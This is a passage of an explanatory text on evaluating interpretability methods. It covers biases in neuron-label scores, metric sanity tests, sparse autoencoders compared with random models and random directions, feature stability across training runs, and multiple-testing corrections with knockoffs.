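Bills and colleagues also searched for directions, or weighted sums of neurons, that are easier to label. They started with random directions and alternated between writing a label and adjusting the direction to raise the score. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, much higher than the average neuron. But the comparison favors the directions, because the search optimized their scores and not the neurons' scores. A fair score for a direction also has to come from text that wasn't used in the search.

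### Why the sample matters

The mixture of excerpts in step 3 is called top-and-random sampling. Researchers use it because most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample might contain no activity. But top-and-random sampling can make a label that is much too broad look almost perfect.

Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1 percent of tokens, and its label fits 1 percent of tokens, including all that activate the neuron. For example, the neuron might respond only to "2000" but be labeled "years". The table compares ordinary text with a sample in which half the tokens activate the neuron.

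| | Ordinary text | Half active, half inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Label fits, neuron active | 100 | 1,000 |
| Label fits, neuron inactive | 900 | 9 |
| Share of fitting tokens that activate the neuron | 10% | 99% |
| Correlation between label and activity | 0.31 | 0.99 |

The label is wrong for nine in ten of the tokens it fits, but the balanced sample contains almost none of those mistakes. Collecting more data in the same way won't help.

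The sample that Bills and colleagues used is less extreme, because most tokens in a top excerpt don't activate the neuron. If the neuron is active on one token in each of the five top excerpts, it is active on about 5 of the 640 tokens. The label fits those five and about six others, if its other matches are spread evenly through the text. The correlation is then about 0.68, still more than twice the correlation in ordinary text.

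Matches are often spread unevenly, however. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, consider a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts will include it only about 0.5 percent of the time. The label would usually get a perfect score, even though the neuron never responds to "2001".

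Researchers can correct for the sampling by weighting active and inactive tokens according to how common each kind is in ordinary text. In the table's example, each active token gets a weight of 0.1 and each inactive one a weight of 99.9. The weighted share of fitting tokens that activate the neuron is then 100/(100 + 899), or 10 percent, which is the correct figure. But this estimate depends heavily on the nine inactive tokens that fit the label. Another sample might easily contain six or 12, which would give 14 or 8 percent. It is more reliable to search specifically for text that fits the label and check whether the neuron activates.

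### Errors in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels, picked at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. To find labels that were too broad, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them in sentences. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

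One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". It also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

On average, the neurons responded to 64 percent of the phrases that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50 percent of the phrases that activated the neurons. Researchers call the first figure precision and the second recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. The scores may be lower partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero as a response. A label that accurately describes a neuron's strong responses would score lower for missing its weak ones.

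When they also paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, the average F1 was 0.00, so the real labels did contain information about their neurons. But this null baseline changes if researchers allow themselves more freedom in the analysis. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a phrase fits a label, using either random neurons or neurons with similar labels.

| Neurons the probe could use | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with matching or similar labels |
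|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Sixteen random neurons nearly match the F1 of 0.73, even though that score looks like an improvement on 0.56. The advantage of the relevant neurons over random ones shrinks from 31 points to 4 as the number of neurons grows.

Among the 300 labels, a higher score from GPT-4 did not predict a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). But all of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is a poor guide to the relation across all 300,000 neurons. Selecting the highest scores also introduces the bias of double dipping, because each score came from only ten excerpts and some of these labels must have passed 0.8 partly by luck.

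Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For a neuron whose label is about years, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the neuron's activity with the activity it had when the prompt contained a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to fit that year. They found little or no effect, even for neurons whose labels had the highest scores. This is not strong evidence against the labels as descriptions of what activates the neurons, because a neuron may respond to years without being able to change the answer alone.

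### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A label can also be accurate for one dataset and wrong for another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the same neuron could seem to encode different concepts in different datasets.

This can happen whenever a neuron responds to more than one kind of input. For example, a neuron might respond equally strongly to legal citations and cooking times. In a collection of court rulings, perhaps one in 1,000 of its strong responses would be to a cooking time, so the top five excerpts would all be about law 99.5 percent of the time. In a collection of recipes, nearly all the top excerpts would be about cooking. GPT-4 would write a different label for each collection, and each label could score well on new excerpts from the same collection.

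Splitting the data doesn't reveal the problem, because both halves come from the same collection. Gurnee and colleagues had the same problem with their neurons for two-word phrases, which responded to many unrelated phrases in more varied text. A better check is to score each label on the other collection, or on a mixture of the two.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that labels only describe a correlation, so even those with high scores could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one reason to study the inside of a model is to anticipate problems in situations nobody has tested. A label that holds only for familiar text is of limited use for that.

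Newer methods allow a neuron to have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the text that strongly activates a neuron into groups and writes a label for each group. The neuron in the example could have one label for law and another for cooking, if the collection contains both kinds of text. But the method defines a neuron by the text that activates it, so each label also needs testing on text that fits the label but might not activate the neuron.

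### Testing the scores themselves

By 2025 researchers were scoring labels in many ways. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed that 18 of these scores have the same structure. Each compares two lists of numbers, the unit's activity on every input and how well the label fits every input. The studies differ in the formula that compares the lists, the inputs, who or what judges the fit, and whether they score whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens.

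Researchers often test a neuron's label by showing people the images that activate the neuron most and asking whether the label fits. This measures only recall. If a neuron responds to dogs and cats, the label "animal" fits all the images that activate it most, so it scores as well as the correct label, "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for such weaknesses. The missing-labels test, described at the start, deletes half of a concept's labels at random to simulate a written label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which simulates a written label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than a thousandth of its range for over 90 percent of units in every version of the tests.

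Researchers can calculate AUROC in two directions. The version defined earlier compares a unit's activity on inputs with and without the concept. The reverse version is the chance that the label fits an activating input better than a non-activating one, counting ties as half.

The middle columns below are for an ideal unit that is active on exactly the inputs with a concept, which make up 0.1 percent of all inputs. Every score is 1 before the changes. The last two columns give the average share of units whose score fell in experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues on eight sets of units from image and language models.

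| Score | Half of labels missing | Twice as many labels | Units that fell, missing labels | Units that fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 96% | 99% |
| AUROC, as defined earlier | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
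| AUROC, reversed | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.58 | 0.999 | 88% | 60% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 24% | 70% |

Only the first five passed. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the averages. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over all cut-offs.

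AUROC fails on rare concepts because it averages over all inputs labeled as lacking the concept. When half the labels are missing, the inputs that lost their labels join this group, which makes up 99.95 percent of the total. They still activate the unit, but they are only one in 2,000 of the group, so they hardly affect the score. If the concept were present in 10 percent of inputs, the same deletion would lower AUROC from 1 to 0.97. The reversed version has the corresponding weakness for labels that are too broad.

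Correlation passes with ordinary sampling but fails with top-and-random sampling because, as in the example about years, half of the sample activates the unit and the extra labels rarely appear in the other half. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang and colleagues found such low F1 scores for labels that GPT-4 scored highly.

The tests set a minimum standard. A score that falls by only 0.0002 still ranks the correct label first if there is no sampling error, but in practice the error would usually be larger than that. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also measured how well each score separated correct labels from incorrect ones, using units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where random guessing gives about 0 and perfect separation gives 1, correlation did best at 0.88, though top-and-random sampling lowered it to 0.66.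 F1 reached 0.81, no better than a version of accuracy that failed the tests, which gives equal weight to inputs with and without the concept. F1 requires a cut-off between active and inactive, and no single cut-off suits every unit.

They also recommend testing a label on data that wasn't used to write it. This removes double dipping but not the bias from top-and-random sampling, which researchers need to address separately.

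### Claims that most neurons are understandable

In late 2026, researchers at two AI companies argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the early labels suggested. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project that labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. That project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

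The new estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two poles. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

These percentages are judgments about how many jobs a neuron has, so they can't be compared directly with label scores. They depend on how the auditors treat weak activity and what they consider one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An auditor could count either neuron as having one job with offshoots or several jobs.

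The definition probably matters more than the sample size. With only 100 randomly chosen poles, an estimate of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points, but a stricter definition of "one job" could change the estimate by much more.

Auditors who are free to revise the label can look for any description that unites the examples, so a mismatched label is not quite the right null for this claim. A more informative control would give them the strongest examples from random mixtures of neurons or, without telling them, examples from two unrelated neurons. If they found one main job in half of these cases, the 90 percent figure would be much less impressive than if they found one in 5 percent.

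In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another language model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. If half the passages activated the neuron, a mismatched description would score about 50 percent.

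This comparison has the same weakness as top-and-random sampling. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the predictions are wrong 5 percent of the time whether or not it fires. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the neuron would be predicted to fire in 95 of the 100 that activate it, but also in 495 that don't, so only 16 percent of the positive predictions would be correct. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description that is right about the general topic but wrong about the details can still distinguish activating passages from random ones.

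Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token where it was strongly active. Putting the simulated activity back into the model repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The appropriate null is a constant high value, which might repair some of the damage without any description. Another test, which is harder to pass by chance, used new text written from the descriptions. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be very unlikely with a mismatched description. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that strongly activates the neurons, but other things may activate them too.

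The companion paper also argues that neurons are easier to study because few of them matter at a time. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse features. Sparsity leaves fewer activations to explain, but it doesn't show whether any particular explanation is right.

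In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent limit, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

The study also raises a question about the baseline for selectivity. Tigges and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Neurons in these groups look unusually selective on the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. At least in those two models, then, much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This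 may not apply to the model in the companion paper, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. The same group has announced a study to test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate directly.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. To put that rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a random sample would need about 300 cases with no instance of a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts.

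This result is compatible with neurons responding to many unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the model is recalling who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is naming John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs have little else in common. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", so this activity-based label misses the simplest account of what the neuron does.

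Part of this consistency follows from the design of language models. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so the input can change only the size and sign of the contribution. The vector could still combine two unrelated concepts, so the 1 percent figure is not true by definition.

The vectors were read with the J-lens, which estimates which words an internal activation makes more likely. The method averages over many positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. This noise could hide a second concept or make an unrelated one appear.

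Researchers could build a null for this measurement by replacing each neuron's vector with a random one of the same length and counting again. Shuffling labels would not give a null, because the measurement does not match written labels to neurons. A random vector might rarely seem to contribute two unrelated concepts because it rarely contributes even one that a person can recognize. The 1 percent figure is therefore strong evidence for understandable neurons only if most of the other cases contain one clear concept and random vectors produce such cases much less often.

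A more practical test is whether the neurons are useful. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on their descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Keyword search is a demanding baseline for a label because it measures how well the task can be done using the words in the description without the neuron.

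## Sparse autoencoders compared with random models and random directions

A neuron is hard to label if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for these combinations. The resulting features often score well, but so do features from language models with random weights and from autoencoders with partly random weights.

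### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained their autoencoder as follows.

1. Run text through the language model and record the neurons' activations, x, at each token. They used about 8 billion tokens.
2. Compute the activity of every feature as f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This part of the autoencoder is the encoder.
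3. Reconstruct the activations as x̂ = W_d f + b. This part is the decoder, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust the weights to make |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f as small as possible. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at once.

They mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. Many newer designs directly limit how many features can be active. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero.

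Training a sparse autoencoder involves no named concepts, so researchers have to check afterwards whether its features match any. They usually start with explained variance, the R² of the reconstruction. They also compute label scores, test whether single features identify known concepts, and check whether changing a feature changes the model's output as expected.

In Bricken and colleagues' study, one of the researchers rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of all tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature.

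### Random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders can get good scores on a language model that has learned nothing. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
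|---|---|---|
| Initial | Pythia's own weights before training | also from before training |
| Fully random | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random |
| Random except embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | trained |
| Noise control | trained | a new random vector each time a token occurs |

Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and a larger language model wrote a label for each feature. The larger model then read the label alongside passages with some tokens highlighted, and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Heap and colleagues scored these judgments by AUROC.

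In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped. The noise control scored close to chance (0.5), so the labeling method does not always give high scores. The random versions' explained variance was also generally closer to the trained model's than the noise control's was. The pattern held when some of the autoencoders were trained on ten times as much text.

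With 100 features per autoencoder, small differences would be hard to detect. If the scores of individual features had a standard deviation of 0.15, each autoencoder's average score would have a standard error of 0.015, and a gap of less than about 0.04 between two autoencoders could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that any advantage of trained models in label scores is small, but it doesn't rule out a small advantage.

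In an earlier control, Bricken and colleagues found the features of a trained one-layer model easier to interpret than those of a randomized version. They shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", and they could not make much sense of the others. They compared the features by reading them, but Heap and colleagues cite the study as evidence that label scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

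Heap and colleagues attribute the difference in results to model size. Their random versions of Pythia 70M also had relatively low label scores, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. The dictionaries also grew, from about 33,000 to 262,000 features, and Heap and colleagues suggest that features in larger dictionaries are more specific and so easier to label. The studies also recorded different activations. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons' outputs, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the layers so far. Single tokens may be easier to recover from the residual stream.

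### Token entropy

A feature that responds to one token is easy to label, even in a random network. To measure how common such features are, Heap and colleagues took the text that most activated each feature and calculated the share of the feature's total activity on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is the feature's token entropy, which is zero if all the activity is on one token.

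| Model | Token entropy | Label scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | rises in later layers | high, even for some features with high entropy |
| Random | usually lower | high mainly for features with low entropy |
| Noise control | high in every layer | near chance |

Token entropy separates trained from random models, but the noise control also has high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of learning. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels. Limited data makes entropy estimates too low, as it does for spike trains. This bias is largest for features that respond to many tokens, so it would tend to shrink the difference between trained and random models rather than create it.

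Token entropy also fails to detect some learned features. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the strongest examples for one feature were all about "Economic Development", with most of the activity on the token "Development". The feature's token entropy is probably close to zero, although the feature may depend on the word before. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. Measured by token entropy, all of these would appear as simple as a feature that responds to every "the".

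### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that the input is already in superposition and random networks preserve it. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strengths of many possible properties, most of them zero, and D gives each property a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

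The properties now have different directions, but z is unchanged, so an autoencoder can still look for the same properties.

The second hypothesis is that random networks make their input look sparser than it is. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 sparse properties in 256 dimensions, and Gaussian noise without this structure. Autoencoders could represent the structured data with much less activity than the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input.

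They leave open which effect matters more in language models. The second could help explain good reconstruction, but it could not explain readable labels by itself. A feature can match a label only if its activity is consistently related to the text. In the noise control, where tokens have no consistent vectors, label scores fell to chance.

### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted designs:

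- In a frozen decoder, the features' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine each feature's activity are random. The autoencoder learns only the activity thresholds and the decoder.

They trained the autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. To score each feature's label, they had a language model use it to separate 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. The paper's summary gives scores of 0.87 for restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones, but scores varied widely among the restricted designs. In one type of autoencoder, features averaged 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder, while only about 30 percent scored above 0.7 with the frozen encoder.

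The sparse probing test selected the single feature that differed most between inputs with and without a concept, then measured how accurately that feature identified the concept. The causal editing test tried to change one fact about a subject without affecting others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The table gives averages over three training runs on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 of 73,728 features active at each token.

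| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No information | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

In the paper's headline comparisons, the restricted designs scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the fully trained autoencoder. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single restricted design matched the fully trained autoencoder on everything. Picking the best design separately for each score also favors the restricted designs. Korznikov and colleagues tested five restricted versions, because they tried two kinds of random start for some designs. If all five were equally good and each average had a standard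 error of 0.015, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.017 better than it was.

Across both models, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Each design had only three runs, so some of the other comparisons may have missed real differences. "Nearly match" would describe the probing results better than "match".

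Some of the ties in editing are uninformative. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In Llama, one restricted autoencoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero, and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. All the designs scored between 0.48 and 0.54 in Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, so hardly any edits can have worked in either. Only the results from layer 12 of Gemma can show much about editing.

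### What a tie can show

One objection is that a half-frozen autoencoder still learns from a trained language model. Label scores and sparse probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both designs with restricted decoders let the encoder learn, so the activations used for these scores are learned rather than random.

The soft-frozen directions are not very random either. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

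0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (a new direction)

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever direction training favors. For two random directions in this model, the cosine is typically about 0.02. But this freedom explains only part of the result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which reduces 0.6 to about 0.31, editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

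The frozen encoder is a better null for the claim that a feature encodes a concept, because its features respond to random directions. It kept about 62 percent of the fully trained autoencoder's advantage over chance in probing, compared with 87 percent for the frozen decoder. Its label scores were also much lower. Learning when a feature should be active therefore makes a difference, which the scores partly reflect.

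Even random directions in a trained model can track concepts, as random neurons do, and a search through 73,728 of them will find some that track a concept well. A tie with a frozen encoder would therefore mean that the score doesn't show whether the autoencoder found special directions, though its features could still be related to concepts. A paper whose only evidence for its features is a score that restricted autoencoders can match has little evidence that training found anything special. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and they recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design and comparing them on every score.

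Some scores do distinguish trained autoencoders from random controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for an image model with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. Two versions of a matching score were much lower for both controls. Another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

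### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations, so that they knew the true features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and level of activity, and counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

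When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. A related design, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200 features, despite an explained variance of about 0.67.

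Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. The recovery rates may not apply to language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and more crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions compared with 160 in 2,304 for the Gemma autoencoders. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

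### Agreement between training runs

If a language model has one true set of features, autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by matching each feature in one autoencoder with a unique counterpart in another. They chose the matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

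Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of only 15 features and found that 93.3 percent matched between runs, although it required a match on only one set of weights.

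Some features are much more likely than others to reappear. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one of them. If every feature had the same 58 percent chance of being missing from any other run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, would be missing from all eight other runs.

Features that reappeared more often had higher label scores on average, but some features without a counterpart also scored well. One of these, labeled as responding to definite articles and other words common in legal language, scored 0.91. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27 and a label about punctuation and short connecting words.

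Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) followed up on both this result and the random-model test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs, counting a match when two features' decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared about 75 percent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Chance matches are very unlikely at this threshold, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14.

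When the experiment was repeated on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, while label scores could remain high. Agreement between runs therefore revealed a difference that label scores did not. Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, which were active less often.

This is also evidence against the idea that trained autoencoders merely make good use of nearly random directions. Korznikov and colleagues raised that possibility because many decoder directions in one autoencoder were still close to their starting points early in training. But if two features start in unrelated directions and tilt towards the same target until each has a cosine of 0.8 with its own start, their cosine with each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Features that reappear with a cosine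 of 0.7 must have moved further from their starting points.

Feature stability depends on the autoencoder's design. In the table of GPT-2 results, an unstable feature reappears in at most 5 percent of runs and a stable one in at least 95 percent. JumpReLU learns a separate activity threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
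| ReLU with an activity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

TopK was the least stable of these designs, but it was the best at recovering the true features in the artificial data. Stability is therefore not a measure of accuracy, and an autoencoder could make the same mistake in every run.

Runs can also agree for trivial reasons. Two frozen decoders with the same random starting weights would agree perfectly without learning anything. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces the reported stability of one autoencoder design to the fact that all the runs started with the same decoder. An autoencoder can reconstruct well before it has finished learning. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training, agreement between runs was within 1.5 percent of the agreement between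 random dictionaries, even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability along with reconstruction error.

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same subspace (a limited set of dimensions), even though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the plane in every run but divided it differently, so features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also reports nearly identical overall results from autoencoders with three different random starts, although their individual features differed. A researcher who labels one unstable feature may be describing a real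 part of the model's activity, but another run could divide that part into features with different labels.

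## Choosing the sparse features that carry a given concept

Researchers often want only the few sparse features that carry one concept, such as positive sentiment, so they test every feature in a dictionary for a relation to that concept. Dictionaries are so large that, without correction for multiple testing, most of the features they find will be false positives.

Suppose 200 of a dictionary's 32,768 features are related to sentiment, and a test at p < 0.05 detects 80 percent of them. The researcher finds 160 related features, but 5 percent of the other 32,568 also pass by chance, which adds about 1,630 false positives. About 91 percent of the features that pass are therefore unrelated to sentiment.

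A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. A permutation test then needs at least 655,359 shuffles per feature for any feature to pass. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs at least 4,095 shuffles per feature for 160 features to pass together.

Correction also loses real findings. The table assumes that all 200 related features are equally strong and that the test scores follow a normal distribution.

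| Rule | Related features found | False findings | Related, with four times the text | False, with four times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 160 | 1,630 | 200 | 1,630 |
| Bonferroni | 4 | 0.05 | 157 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 16 | 0.8 | 195 | 10 |

Both corrections miss more than 90 percent of the related features with the original amount of text. With four times as much text, Benjamini–Hochberg finds nearly all of them, while the uncorrected test produces just as many false findings as before.

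### Knockoffs

All three rules test whether a feature has any relation to the concept. Suppose feature A tracks sentiment, and feature B has nothing to do with sentiment except that it tends to be active when A is. With enough text, B will pass too. Shuffling B's activity does not expose the problem, because it also breaks B's link with A.

Knockoffs are artificial features that keep such links. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used them to look for sentiment features in Pythia-70M.

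1. Run 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model, each labeled positive or negative, and record the activity of 32,768 sparse features in layer 3.
2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activity, because the method needs more sentences than features.
3. Generate a knockoff of each feature, with the same average and variance as the original and the same correlations with all the other features. This step does not use the labels.
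4. Train one classifier to predict the labels from all 512 features and 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.
5. Score each feature by W = |its weight| − |its knockoff's weight|.
6. Find the lowest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1. Select the features with W ≥ t.

For a single feature x with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the knockoff is

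(1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) × random noise

This also has variance 1, and its correlation with x is 1 − s. With more features, the formula uses their full covariance matrix.

If a feature adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other features provide, the classifier is as likely to rely more on its knockoff as on the original, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many false ones have W at or above t, and step 6 keeps the estimated false share within 10 percent.

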